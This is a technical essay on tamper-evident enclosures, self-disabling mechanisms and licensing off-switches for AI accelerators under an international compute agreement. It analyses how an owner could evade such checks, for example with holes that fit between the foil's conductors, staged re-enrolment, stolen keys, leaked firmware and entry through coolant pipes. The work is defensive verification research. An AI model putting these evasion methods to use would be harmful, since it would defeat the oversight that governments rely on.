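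The chemical change is harder to hide than a broken seal because it takes place in the wall itself. Filling the hole does not reverse the reaction, and cutting out the stained piece causes more staining. An ordinary seal is a separate part, so the owner can break it, open the case and fit a new one that looks the same, leaving no trace on the case.

The owner could still hide a puncture by replacing the whole enclosure with a new one of the same material, which would show no colour change. Inspectors would therefore also want a unique pattern in the material, such as one formed by reflective flakes, and a photograph of it from the day they installed the enclosure. The owner would then have to either reverse the colour change or copy the pattern.

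A wall next to a hot accelerator would have to keep its original colour for years, because a gradual change across the whole surface could hide a small stain. It would also have to remain able to react when pierced.

### Seals in the hands of professionals

The best-known evidence against seals comes from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which spent years trying to defeat them. Defeating a seal meant opening it and then leaving either the original or a fake in place without normal inspection noticing. In the 1990s the team reported defeating all 94 kinds it had tested, both mechanical and electronic, many of them in use for important purposes. A practised person working alone with cheap, widely available tools typically needed a few minutes, and often less than one. More expensive seals were not reliably better. The team later extended the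 work to more than 200 kinds, with similar results.

Johnston still concluded that most of the attacks had simple countermeasures, and that inspectors did much better if they knew how somebody might attack the particular seal they were checking. Giving every inspector that hands-on training is harder than buying a better seal.

Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think it would be difficult to break the seals on a large fraction of the accelerators in a data centre without somebody finding out. They would combine several kinds of barrier and add cameras running round the clock, which data centres usually have already.

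Time is not much of an obstacle, since one person spending a minute on each seal could get through 10,000 in about four working weeks. Mistakes matter more. If the owner leaves a noticeable flaw on one seal in every 100, opening 1,000 of the 10,000 machines leaves 10 flawed seals, and opening all of them leaves 100. Inspectors who examine 300 machines would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding a flaw in the first case and about a 95 per cent chance in the second.

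The reply is fairly strong against large-scale cheating, which training a forbidden model would probably require. It is weaker if a flaw in the seal lets a careful person open it perfectly every time, because the owner then improves with practice and large-scale cheating is no longer easier to detect. The cameras help only if the owner can't tamper with the footage.

The table compares the designs as they might be used on accelerators. For designs that erase or lose a key, it assumes that the inspectors have recorded the matching public key.

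| Design | Power needed | What is recorded | Who can read it | Airflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tamper radio | Constant, with battery backup | An erased key | Anyone who can send the device a challenge | Yes, but fans disturb the signal |
| Spinning mesh | Constant, perhaps 10 watts for the motor | An erased key | Anyone who can send the device a challenge | Yes, through gaps in the mesh |
| Light-carrying coating | None while switched off | A changed light pattern, which gives the wrong key | Anyone who can send the device a challenge | Over the coating, which also covers hot parts |
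| Reflective-particle tag | None | A changed or missing pattern | An inspector with a camera and the reference images | Yes, since the tag covers only a small area |
| Colour-changing wall | None | A permanent stain | Anyone who can see the whole wall | Only through openings, which need separate protection |
| Ordinary seal | None | A broken or altered seal | An inspector trained on that type of seal | Yes |

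## Whether the record can be undone

An inspector sends a sealed accelerator a challenge and gets back a correct signature. The inspector would like to conclude that nobody has opened the enclosure since the first trusted visit. That follows if four premises are true:

1. The owner has to cross the barrier in order to cheat.
2. Crossing the barrier always changes it by more than the noise the device tolerates.
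3. Nobody can repair the changed barrier, or copy its old fingerprint onto a new one.
4. The signature depends on a secret that existed only in the intact barrier.

There is no trace to undo if the owner can cheat without crossing the barrier or can cross it gently enough. If the owner can replace the barrier or has a copy of the key, there is a trace at first, but the owner can remove it or make it irrelevant. The premises that rule out these possibilities each have at least one difficult case.

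### Cheating without touching the barrier

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) studied the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two of the most common terminals in British shops for paying by bank card and PIN. They bought them online for under $20 each.

The Ingenico terminal was well defended for its price, with a switch that detected opening, contacts under the keypad panel, a sensor mesh filling a whole layer of its circuit board, and a coarser mesh around its potted processor. The protections in both terminals mostly worked as intended, and the cryptographic keys inside were fairly safe. But the card and the terminal exchanged the PIN and card details over an unencrypted wire, which the researchers could reach without setting off a sensor.

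With some practice, they could tap it in minutes using improvised tools. On the Ingenico they went through openings in the original design, so the tap left no external marks. On the Dione they made a small hole in the back, where there was no mesh. They repeated the Ingenico attack for a BBC programme on a terminal from a London shop, and got a journalist's PIN and card details without triggering the tamper detection.

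Both terminals had passed Visa's security evaluation, which required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions. Either defeating its tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per device, or planting a PIN-stealing bug would be detected, take more than ten hours, or cost over $25,000. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of these conditions.

Drimer and colleagues blamed the way the parts fitted together. Someone who had worked on a closely related product told them that each module met or exceeded industry best practice, but that its designers had no guidance on its role in the whole system. The payment system's core specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 on testing, and no single document explained what each barrier had to protect. They proposed a short document listing, for every barrier, the attackers it should stop and the data that passes through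 it.

A foil around the whole terminal would have covered the wire, and drilling through it would have ruined the key, so the study isn't evidence that meshes or foils fail to detect holes. But the foil could not have covered the card slot, because customers need to put cards in. Drimer and colleagues also described a thin circuit, which they had not built, that would sit inside the slot and read the data there, bypassing every tamper sensor in the terminal.

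An AI accelerator has a similar problem if its monitoring processor depends on readings from outside the enclosure. The owner could falsify those readings without tampering with the enclosure, and the false report would still carry a genuine signature. Petrie and Aarne warn that readings are easier to fake when the monitor is not on the main data path. They suggest an "interlock", a component inside the enclosure that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator.

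Secrets can also leak through an intact barrier. In tests on two designs, Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) cloned memory-cell PUFs without opening the chips, by exploiting the fact that memory loses its contents gradually. The attack doesn't directly apply to foils, because their fingerprints are not in memory cells, but the key derived from a foil does end up in memory. Garb and colleagues monitor their envelope's voltage supply because, they say, it is the only component an attacker can reach from outside.

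### A hole that fits between the conductors

The tracks in the Fraunhofer cover are 100 micrometres wide, with gaps of the same width. A hole 50 micrometres across can't cut a track in two, so the test for broken electrodes would not detect it. A hole of this size at a random position would miss the tracks in a given layer a quarter of the time, and in both layers about one time in 16.

If the hole did hit a track, the key would probably survive. Each capacitance of about 50 picofarads comes from some 1,800 crossings, so each crossing contributes roughly 28 femtofarads. A 50-micrometre hole through the middle of a crossing removes about a fifth of its area, and therefore about 5.5 femtofarads. That could push one cell into the next interval, since the intervals are about 6.7 femtofarads wide. But the error-correcting code must already correct several wrong cells on a hot day, so it would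 correct this one too. This estimate is rough because it ignores the copper shields and the electric fields at the edges of the tracks.

So crossing the barrier does not always change it enough. The researchers rely on the weaker claim that any hole big enough to be useful to an attacker does. Immler and colleagues assume holes of at least 300 micrometres, a figure they take partly from the payment card industry's rules on mesh spacing. They expect a practical attack to need several holes of that size, or one of 3 to 6 millimetres, because the attacker has to do something to the chips after getting through.

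Smaller holes are hard to use because commercial probe needles are too thick for them. Garb and colleagues add that an ion beam leaves debris at the bottom of a deep hole, which they think rules out holes of around 10 micrometres. They accept that small holes need countermeasures other than error correction.

These limits apply to current tools, and some apply only to commercially available ones. A treaty might last for decades, and the enclosures on accelerators already in use would not improve in that time.

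### A new enclosure around an opened chip

An owner who can get a new foil enclosure could break the old one, tamper with the accelerator, and fit the new one instead of mending the hole. The new foil would have no holes, but its random values would be different, so it could not reproduce the old key.

Whether this matters depends on what the inspectors check. Drimer and Murdoch's team, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Chip, Pin and Tetris* (2006), said that perfect tamper resistance would stop an opened payment terminal from communicating with the bank. But criminals could still replace most of its hardware and present it to customers, who would type in their PINs as usual.

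Like those customers, inspectors who only look at the enclosure could be fooled by a new foil. Like the bank, they won't be fooled if they compare the device's public key with the one they recorded on their first visit. As with IBM's cards, checking only that the certificate is valid would not be enough.

If the enclosure holds only the monitoring processor, the owner can also leave the enclosure sealed and connect the processor to a different accelerator. Petrie and Aarne note that retrofitted hardware may be easier to separate from the accelerator than hardware built into it. The barrier therefore has to surround both the processor and the accelerator.

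Copying the old fingerprint onto the new enclosure would be a more serious attack, because even a recorded key would not expose it. One kind of "physically unclonable function" (PUF) has been cloned, despite the name. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) argued that memory-cell PUFs are poorly suited to the job. They then used a focused ion beam to edit a circuit into a physical clone of their test PUF. When challenged, the clone gave the same response as the original.

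A memory-cell PUF is unusually easy to copy because the copier only needs to make each cell start at 0 or 1, and can read the correct values from the original. Reading them does little damage to the evidence. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues) reports that attackers can remove up to 99 per cent of a chip's thickness without changing the response.

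Copying a foil would take much more precision. Each of the 128 cells would need a value within about 3.4 femtofarads of the middle of the right interval, and each depends on capacitances of around 50 picofarads, so the tolerance is roughly one part in 15,000. A laboratory might be able to trim a foil that finely, but nobody seems to have published an attempt.

The copier would also need to measure the original foil from inside without damaging it. Helfmeier and colleagues say this kind of physical read-out would not work on a coating PUF, because any alteration to the device changes the fingerprint. They cite the Philips coating for this but did not test it, and they write that tamper evidence in PUFs generally is "generally assumed and seldom verified".

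The 2013 result therefore shows that something called "unclonable" may still be possible to clone, but it is weak evidence about foils. A better reason to worry about foils is that Immler and colleagues tested drilling but left removal of the cover out of their attacker model. They consider removal impractical because it would severely damage the cover. An attacker who found a way to remove the cover intact could put it back afterwards and would not need to copy anything.

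### A key that outlives the barrier

An owner might also drill in while the accelerator is running and read the key before the detector reacts. The barrier would still record the intrusion, but the owner could answer every challenge with the stolen key, so the inspectors would see no missing signature.

An in-person inspection would only partly help. The inspector could disconnect the machine from the network before sending the challenge, but a small chip hidden in the case could still answer using the stolen key.

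Petrie and Aarne discuss making the key harder to steal by using a "strong" PUF. This kind has enough randomness to produce many different keys, so the device doesn't have to expose the same one repeatedly. But the device must reuse a key each time it decrypts data encrypted with it. The approach should work better for signatures, since each key could sign once, but then inspectors would have to record a long list of public keys for every device.

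Changing the key regularly doesn't solve the problem either. IBM's cards use the old key to certify the new one, so a thief with the old key can certify a key of their own.

A physical mark is more useful here, because stealing a key doesn't repair the damage. Immler and colleagues suggest that a device could permanently disable itself by blowing fuses when it detects an attack. Inspectors who could examine the fuses would find them blown even if the signatures were still arriving on time. A stain or a broken tag on the outside of the enclosure would also reveal the attack. The owner would then have to defeat both the signatures and the physical mark, which have little in common.

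The secret may also have existed outside the barrier from the start. In the foil designs, the key comes from a random number generator, so anyone who copied it at enrolment could use it for the life of the device without touching the foil.

### Whoever enrols the device controls its record

An owner who can repeat the enrolment can drill through the barrier and then re-enrol the device, which makes the hole part of its normal fingerprint.

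Garb, Obermaier and Ferres designed FORTRESS with a life cycle that includes re-enrolment as well as shipping, so a treaty would need rules for re-enrolment. Inspectors could require the new key to be signed with the old one, as in IBM's cards. An owner who had ruined the barrier would have lost the old key, so they could not get the new one accepted.

But an owner might get around this rule by doing the damage in small stages. Suppose the code corrects up to five wrong cells, and a mended hole disturbs eight. The device would reject the hole if the owner made it all at once. If the owner could disturb four cells, re-enrol, and then disturb the other four, the device would accept both stages, because each enrolment restores the full error allowance. Inspectors would therefore need to limit the number of re-enrolments, or allow them only when an inspector is present.

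They would also need a list of keys that both sides trust. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture of the chips could publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that others could check the tables against each other. They propose this to help accelerators communicate securely, but it would also expose replacements, because no device would respond for one of the listed keys and the new device's key wouldn't be on the list.

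Maintenance can also give an attacker access. A service engineer could disarm the 1980s bank modules on one visit and rob them on the next, and the batteries inside gave the engineer a reason to open them. Anderson says in a talk that the fix was to move the batteries outside, so that nothing inside needed servicing. An accelerator that nobody has a legitimate reason to open is much easier to police than one that must be re-enrolled after every repair.

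### Where each design is weakest

For each design, the table lists the premise that looks most likely to fail. Unless otherwise noted, the entries are for cases where inspectors control enrolment and have recorded the original keys or patterns.

| Design | Premise most in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed mesh | The key existed only in the intact barrier | The device stores the key separately, so an intruder who beats the erasing circuit can keep it |
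| Coating on a chip | The owner has to cross the barrier | The sensors cover a small area, and the back of the chip is open |
| Foil, device switched off | Crossing changes the barrier enough | The error correction can hide a small or well-mended hole |
| Foil, device running | The key existed only in the intact barrier | The key is in memory, and its safety depends on a detector |
| Anti-tamper radio | Crossing changes the barrier enough | Fans and heat force a high alarm threshold, which a thin probe may not reach |
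| Spinning mesh | Crossing changes the barrier enough | The mesh moves slowly and has a hole near the shaft |
| Light-carrying coating | The owner has to cross the barrier | It covers the top of the board but not the edges or the bottom |
| Reflective-particle tag | The owner has to cross the barrier | It protects only the spot where it sits |
| Colour-changing wall without a unique pattern | Nobody can replace the barrier | A new wall has no stain |
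| Ordinary seal | Nobody can repair or replace the barrier | The Los Alamos team defeated every kind it tested |

The foil protects best against replacement, though a battery-backed mesh with recorded keys does about as well. The foil's advantage over the mesh is that it needs no battery to protect a device that is switched off, which matters less for an accelerator that runs around the clock than for a module in a warehouse.

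### What a state could probably do

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. This is an informed opinion rather than a test result. Based on the public literature, they think these enclosures are very difficult to get past. They also mention rumours of US government projects with more advanced defences, so the best enclosures may not be on sale.

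The first half of that judgement would surprise few people in the field. According to Immler and colleagues, security certification assumes that some attack will always succeed. Evaluators score the effort needed for a complete attack, which must involve more than making a hole, and the product passes if the score is high enough.

The cost per device matters more for a treaty. If a state spends F on developing an attack and c on each device, then n devices cost

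F + n × c

The value of c makes a real difference only to large-scale cheating. If F is $100 million, opening ten devices costs about $100 million whether c is $200 or $20,000. Opening 10,000 costs $102 million if c is $200 and $300 million if c is $20,000.

The payment terminals show how far off an official estimate of c can be. At the ten hours in Visa's criteria, bugging 10,000 devices would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. At five minutes each, which is closer to what Drimer and colleagues needed, it would take about five months. An IBM enclosure is far better than a $20 terminal, but no one has published a measurement of c for any enclosure around an AI accelerator.

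A state would also ruin some devices while practising, and each ruined device on the inspectors' list would stop signing, so the state would prefer to practise on spares that the inspectors had never recorded. Drimer and colleagues similarly bought two of each terminal so that they could take one apart and attack the other. An agreement would need to account for spare enclosures as carefully as for the accelerators.

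## What a lost key does to an AI chip

A thief who breaks into a bank's hardware security module wants the keys. If the module erases them in time, the thief is left with ordinary electronics, and the bank can load its backup keys into a new module. Someone who breaks into an AI accelerator usually wants the processor itself. Its multiplication circuits do not use the attestation key, so they work just as well after it is erased.

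*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the attacker may be the chip's own user. An owner who plans to train a forbidden model doesn't need the key for that, so erasing the key takes away nothing they want.

Losing the key does limit a chip's use if other devices rely on the key. Petrie and Aarne describe clusters in which each guarantee processor encrypts its outgoing data and gives the session key only to approved devices. An accelerator that has lost its private key can't decrypt the session key, so it can't join a training run with sealed accelerators. A developer could also encrypt a model so that only particular sealed devices can run it. But an owner who has opened 1,000 accelerators can still connect them to each other and train a new model from scratch.

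### How soon anybody notices

Inspectors who rely on visits may not learn about an intrusion for months, until the accelerator fails to sign their challenge. A regular "all OK" message shortens the wait.

Suppose an owner opens 1,000 accelerators the day after an inspection and starts using them immediately. The unrecorded use before discovery is the number of chips multiplied by the days until the next check. That is about 90,000 chip-days with inspections every 90 days, about 1,000 with a signed message every day, and about 42 with one every hour.

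For comparison, Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips over 56 days, or about 115,000 chip-days. The owner would get nearly four-fifths of that total in the 90-day gap and less than 1 per cent in the one-day gap. Newer accelerators also do more work in a day than an H800.

Each daily message has to answer a new challenge or include the time from a clock inside the enclosure. Otherwise the owner could collect 90 signed messages in advance, open the accelerator, and send one each day.

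A chip that nobody has tampered with can also fail to send its message. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 GPUs, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about nine a day, mostly because of hardware problems. Not every interruption would stop a chip from sending its message, but inspectors of a fleet that size should expect a few missing messages on an ordinary day.

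A thousand missing messages would stand out, so a careful owner might open nine accelerators a day and report them as broken. If nobody examined them until the next inspection, they could provide about 36,000 chip-days over the 90 days. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggest that devices should log when they are switched off, and that owners should be required to explain the gaps. Owners would need to hand over failed devices within a short deadline, because an opened accelerator remains useful until then.

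### Evidence about the past, promises about the future

Discovering the intrusion ends the secrecy, but the accelerators keep running. If the owner then bars the inspectors, 1,000 opened accelerators provide another 365,000 chip-days of computing in a year.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of agreement on this basis in their 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), their name for accelerators with a guarantee processor in a secure enclosure. In a verification-only agreement, owners can use their accelerators however they like, but others can ask for proof of what they did and retaliate if they don't get it. Tamper evidence is enough for this kind of agreement.

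A binding commitment is a rule that owners place on their own chips and cannot remove for a set period. If opening the enclosure removes the rule, the owner can end the commitment at any time. The chip therefore has to disable itself before an intruder can remove the rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper response that always wipes the secrets, including the signing key, and can optionally destroy the AI chip as well.

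A government that seizes a foreign company's data centre won't care that the accelerators have stopped signing if they still work. Seizure is therefore a clear case for having the loss of the key disable the chip as well.

Verification alone may be enough to sustain an agreement. In a simple game-theoretic model, Petrie and colleagues find that an agreement can be stable if three conditions hold. Cheating must be discovered early enough that the cheat has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the AI race. The parties must also put the chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10 per cent or more, and must not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why a daily message could matter as much as a self-destruct mechanism.

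Self-disablement doesn't make an agreement permanent, because a state that manufactures chips can start making unrestricted ones. Aarne and Petrie also expect that inspectors would still have to check random devices, since nobody could assume that early enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof.

### Locking up the firmware

Firmware is the low-level software a chip needs to start. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the start-up checks in Nvidia GPUs for confidential computing. Both code built into the GPU and a separate security component authenticate the firmware of a small start-up processor, which then starts the processor that manages the GPU. Because these checks establish that the firmware is genuine, not that an enclosure is intact, a GPU inside a drilled enclosure would still start.

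Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting essential firmware with the key derived from the barrier. After an intrusion, the accelerator can't decrypt its firmware. With a PUF barrier, this works even if the owner drills into it while the power is off.

A running accelerator has already decrypted its firmware, so it could keep working without the key until the next restart. Like a board inside a foil, it would also need a detector, in this case one that cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne say that an active sensor can respond in about a millisecond, while deriving a key from a PUF may take seconds.

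The main objection is that one leak could make every disabled chip usable again. Even if each chip encrypted its firmware with a different key, the decrypted firmware would be the same on all of them, so an attacker would need only one readable copy. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could supply it. They also consider encrypting the tuned settings that a chip needs to run properly. If those settings differed from chip to chip, a leaked set would restore only one chip, although an attacker who obtained the tuning procedure could still restore all of them.

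Retrofitting has a similar problem, because the owner may have a copy of the old firmware, which the accelerator would still accept. The scheme would therefore depend on rollback protection, which some devices have and which rejects older versions. For early systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift version in which sensors trigger erasure of the start-up memory. An owner with a copy of the memory's contents could presumably write them back or solder in a new memory chip.

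### Damaging the chip on purpose

The other proposals physically damage the chip, and a leaked file can't reverse that damage. An antifuse is a component that starts as a gap in a circuit and becomes a permanent connection when it receives a high voltage. Chips already use antifuses as memory that can be written only once. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes spreading thousands or millions of antifuses through an accelerator, so that setting them switches off nearby parts such as the multiplication circuits.

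Energy should not be a serious obstacle. If each antifuse took a microjoule, a million would take one joule, which an accelerator drawing 1,200 watts uses in less than a millisecond. But the intruder may cut the power first, so capacitors near the antifuses would have to store the energy.

It is still unclear whether someone could reverse the change. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated focused ion beam could repair antifuses quickly. At one second per repair, one machine would take nearly 12 days to repair a million antifuses, and almost 32 years to repair 1,000 accelerators with a million antifuses each. A shared wire that switched off many circuits at once would be a much easier target, so the designer would have to avoid using one.

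Antifuses can't be retrofitted because they have to be part of the chip's design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once the manufacturer starts work, accelerators with built-in changes would take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

One proposal for existing accelerators is to add capacitors that charge during normal operation and, after an intrusion, release a voltage high enough to destroy parts of the chip. This needs only fairly simple additions outside the main chip.

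Researchers at the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell have demonstrated damage of this kind. TechSpot's *Researchers develop self-destructing circuits to defend against attacks, counterfeiting* describes two methods. One raises the voltage until metal atoms move and leave gaps in the wiring. The other applies about 2.5 volts to transistors built for less than one volt, which breaks down their insulation and causes short circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* reports that the team used a 3-nanometre test chip, so the second method works on very modern transistors.

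However, IEEE Spectrum's *hardwired to self destruct* describes the invention as a way to destroy a chip's fingerprint. Destroying the fingerprint is a more thorough way of losing the key, but it doesn't show whether a surge could disable an entire accelerator. A large GPU has many capacitors and regulators that smooth out its power supply, and these might absorb part of the surge. Partial damage might not disable the GPU, since manufacturers already sell GPUs with some faulty blocks switched off. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days describes the technology as still under development.

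The most violent option is nanothermite, a powdered mixture that burns extremely fast and hot. Rossi, Sevely and colleagues printed a layer of aluminium and copper oxide nanothermite, with an added copper compound, onto a memory chip. Once ignited, the layer broke up the chip in less than a millisecond. They designed it to be added to any chip without special preparation.

Of these methods, this one has the best demonstration of speed and retrofitting, but it was done on a memory chip, which is much easier to cover than an accelerator with a cooler pressed against it. Petrie and colleagues like that the result is unambiguous, but worry about manufacturing and safety. Data centre operators would have to accept thousands of small incendiary charges in their racks.

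| Method | Speed | Can it be retrofitted? | Result of an accidental trigger | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted firmware | At the next restart, or sooner if a detector cuts the power | Perhaps, if the chip rejects its old firmware | The manufacturer could restore the device | Proposed for accelerators |
| Antifuses | Probably milliseconds | No | Permanent loss | Chips use antifuses as memory, but disabling an accelerator with them is a proposal |
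| Stored charge | Probably milliseconds | Yes, in principle | Permanent loss of some or all of the chip | Over-voltage damage on a test chip |
| Nanothermite | Under a millisecond after ignition | Yes, if it fits beside the cooler | Permanent loss and a burn hazard | Destruction of a memory chip |

Both demonstrations involve an owner who wants the chip destroyed. Rossi's team wanted to protect classified data, and Eric Hunt-Schroeder, who led the Vermont work, talks about destroying parts that a company has finished with. The owner of a monitored accelerator wants to keep the chip working and has months to find a way to prevent its destruction. Like key-erasing meshes, antifuses, capacitors and nanothermite need a sensor to trigger them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

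### False triggers and tests

*Provably safe systems* (2023) warns that fuses that can destroy an accelerator could also be used to deny people the use of their own hardware. A hostile state that could trigger the fuses remotely might destroy a rival's whole fleet in seconds.

Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the tamper detection and response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that a hacker who took over the processor could not trigger them. This doesn't stop a saboteur inside the building from triggering them, or an accident such as a cooling failure that pushes a whole room of accelerators past the temperature limit. Even a rare false trigger matters when the owner loses an expensive accelerator to it.

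The 2024 design adds another risk of accidental destruction, because the antifuses also fire if the power fails. A battery powers the system when the accelerator is unplugged, but an accelerator in storage would destroy itself if its battery went flat.

Fully testing a self-destruct mechanism leaves its accelerator unusable. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. A batch of 10,000 accelerators would get 10 tests, and even if a quarter of the mechanisms were faulty, all 10 would pass about one time in 18. With 100 tests from a batch of 100,000, a fault that common would almost certainly show up.

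### Chips that stop without permission

An accelerator could also need regular permission to keep working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting many small security blocks throughout the chip, each controlling a simple but essential function, such as addition. Each block has an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, and each operation uses some of it. When it runs out, the block stops its part of the chip.

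If the issuer gives licences only to accelerators that pass attestation, an intrusion leads to a shutdown without an explosive or surge. With licences that last a day, the 1,000 opened accelerators would provide about 1,000 chip-days, even if their owner no longer cared about being discovered. An accidental shutdown would also be reversible, because a new licence restarts the chip.

To get around this, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. A licence check in firmware would be quicker to introduce, and Petrie and Aarne think existing accelerators might support one. But an attacker would have only one check to defeat. The embedded version needs a new chip design and is still a proposal.

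Licences also create a new secret to steal, since anyone with the issuer's signing key could license every opened accelerator. And the issuer can shut down other people's chips. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve this kind of authorisation, so that no government could grant or withhold it alone.

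## Heat, coolant and cables

Erased keys, antifuses and licences all depend on a barrier that encloses the accelerator. The barriers with the best record surround hardware that gives off little heat. An HSM card powered by an ordinary PCI Express slot can draw at most 75 watts, and 20 watts is a plausible working figure. Petrie and Aarne give up to 1,200 watts for a single Nvidia B200, a current accelerator when they wrote in April 2025.

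Rubin, the Nvidia generation that reached data centres in the second half of 2026, needs nearly twice as much. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the GPU at 2,300 watts, up from an earlier 1,800. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, also lists a 2,300-watt version. Neither source is an Nvidia specification, but the cooling equipment on sale is consistent with both. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* offers 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack of 72 GPUs, or about 3,150 watts for each GPU and its share of the other processors and the networking.

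### Conducting heat through a barrier

A security foil is mostly plastic, which conducts heat badly. To push heat through a flat layer, one side has to be hotter than the other by

ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the heat in watts, t is the thickness of the layer, A is its area, and k is the thermal conductivity of the material. An ordinary polymer has a k of about 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin (W/mK). Mixing in particles that conduct heat can raise this to about 5. A difference of one kelvin (K) is the same as one degree Celsius.

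The table applies the formula to a layer 0.2 millimetres thick.

| Device | Heat | Area | Temperature difference, polymer | Temperature difference, filled layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM card | 20 W | 100 cm² | 2 K | Under 0.1 K |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 16 cm² | 750 K | 30 K |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | 16 cm² | About 1,440 K | About 58 K |

The thickness and areas are illustrative. Sixteen square centimetres is roughly the area of two of the largest GPU chips side by side, the layout Nvidia uses in the B200 and Rubin.

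A plastic foil barely raises the temperature of the HSM card, but a GPU under the same foil would be destroyed by its own heat. According to 2CRSi, coolant enters a Rubin rack at about 45 °C. Even the filled layer would add 58 K, bringing the chip to 103 °C before counting any other thermal resistance between the chip and the coolant. Processors generally have to stay below about 100 °C.

A designer could make the layer thinner or use a material that conducts heat better. At 5 W/mK, a layer would have to be about 0.035 millimetres thick to keep the temperature difference to 10 K for Rubin. That is about a seventh of the thickness of the Fraunhofer cover, which needs two layers of electrodes and two shields. Aluminium nitride, an electrically insulating ceramic, conducts heat at around 170 W/mK. A 0.2-millimetre sheet of it would add less than 2 K.

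So the material need not rule out a barrier here, but the joints would still be a problem. Hard surfaces never touch perfectly, so engineers fill the gaps with thermal paste, and an extra layer needs an extra joint. If the paste is 0.05 millimetres thick and conducts 5 W/mK, that joint would make Rubin run about 14 K hotter. A thin ceramic sheet is also brittle, and it would sit under a cooler that presses hard on the chip.

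### Between the chip and the cold plate

In a liquid-cooled machine, coolant runs through channels in a cold plate, a metal block pressed against the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the barrier between the plate and the chip, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well.

In this position, the barrier could stay closed while a technician replaced a leaking cold plate. It would also cover the back of the chip, which the Philips coating left open.

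The first barrier leaves open the whole underside of the chip, where thousands of contacts connect the chip to the board. An attacker could come in through the board or slide a tool in at the edge. A second barrier would have to cover the board and meet the first all the way round. Conductors would have to run across the join, so that prising it apart breaks them.

The top layer could be a resistance mesh or a grid of capacitors. A capacitive grid would need a grounded shield above it. Without the shield, the metal cold plate would affect the readings, and refitting the plate slightly differently might set off an alarm. The shield adds to the thickness that the heat has to cross. A resistance mesh is less sensitive to nearby metal, so it may suit this position better.

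### Pipes through the wall

If the enclosure contains the cold plate as well as the chip, the coolant carries the heat out, so the wall can be as thick as the designer likes, but the coolant pipes have to pass through it.

2CRSi says that coolant leaves a Rubin rack at roughly 55 to 65 °C, 10 to 20 degrees warmer than it entered. At that rise, carrying away 2,300 watts takes about 1.6 to 3.3 litres of water a minute. If the water flows at 1.5 metres per second, each pipe needs a bore of 5 to 7 millimetres. Every accelerator would therefore have two holes for coolant pipes, each about the size that Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to need.

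An attacker who pushed a tool up the coolant pipe would still have to cut through metal to reach the electronics, either through the cold plate or through the side of the pipe just after it enters the enclosure. The foil on the outer wall would not register either cut, because the tool would have come in through an opening that was there at enrolment. To detect such a cut, the designer would have to extend the mesh along the pipes and around the cold plate, except where the plate touches the chip.

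Other sensors could help while the machine is running. A tool in the pipe would disturb the flow and pressure, and a cut would leak coolant into the enclosure, where a moisture sensor could detect it. An attacker could avoid both effects by switching the accelerator off and draining the pipes first. Petrie and Aarne suggest a defensive layer across the pipe that lets liquid through. A porous metal plug would fit that description, but it would slow the coolant and could clog, so an operator would want to be able to replace it from outside.

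The joint between the coolant pipe and the mesh needs particular care. In the communications card with the same layers as IBM's 4758, the mesh broke at the cable hole during heating tests. A coolant pipe would heat and cool the mesh around it every time a workload started or stopped.

### A closed loop inside the enclosure

Another option from Petrie and Aarne is to circulate the coolant in a closed loop inside the barrier and pass its heat to the building's coolant through a heat exchanger set into the barrier. No pipe crosses the barrier, but the heat exchanger's wall becomes part of it and needs sensing like the rest.

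A heat exchanger can spread the heat over as much surface as there is room for, whereas at the chip it all has to go through 16 square centimetres. By the same formula, passing 2,300 watts with a temperature difference of 10 K takes about 92 square centimetres of the filled layer from the table, a square less than 10 centimetres across. Even the plain polymer, which would need a difference of 1,440 K at the chip, needs only 0.23 square metres, which could fit into a small box as a stack of plates. Each plate would need its own electrodes, and the two liquids would need some extra temperature difference to get the heat in and out of the surfaces, but these are ordinary engineering problems.

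To keep the chip at the same temperature despite the extra 10 degrees, the building would have to supply water at 35 °C instead of 45 °C. 2CRSi explains that warm water lets data centres in many climates do without energy-hungry chillers. Some of those data centres would need chillers again at 35 °C.

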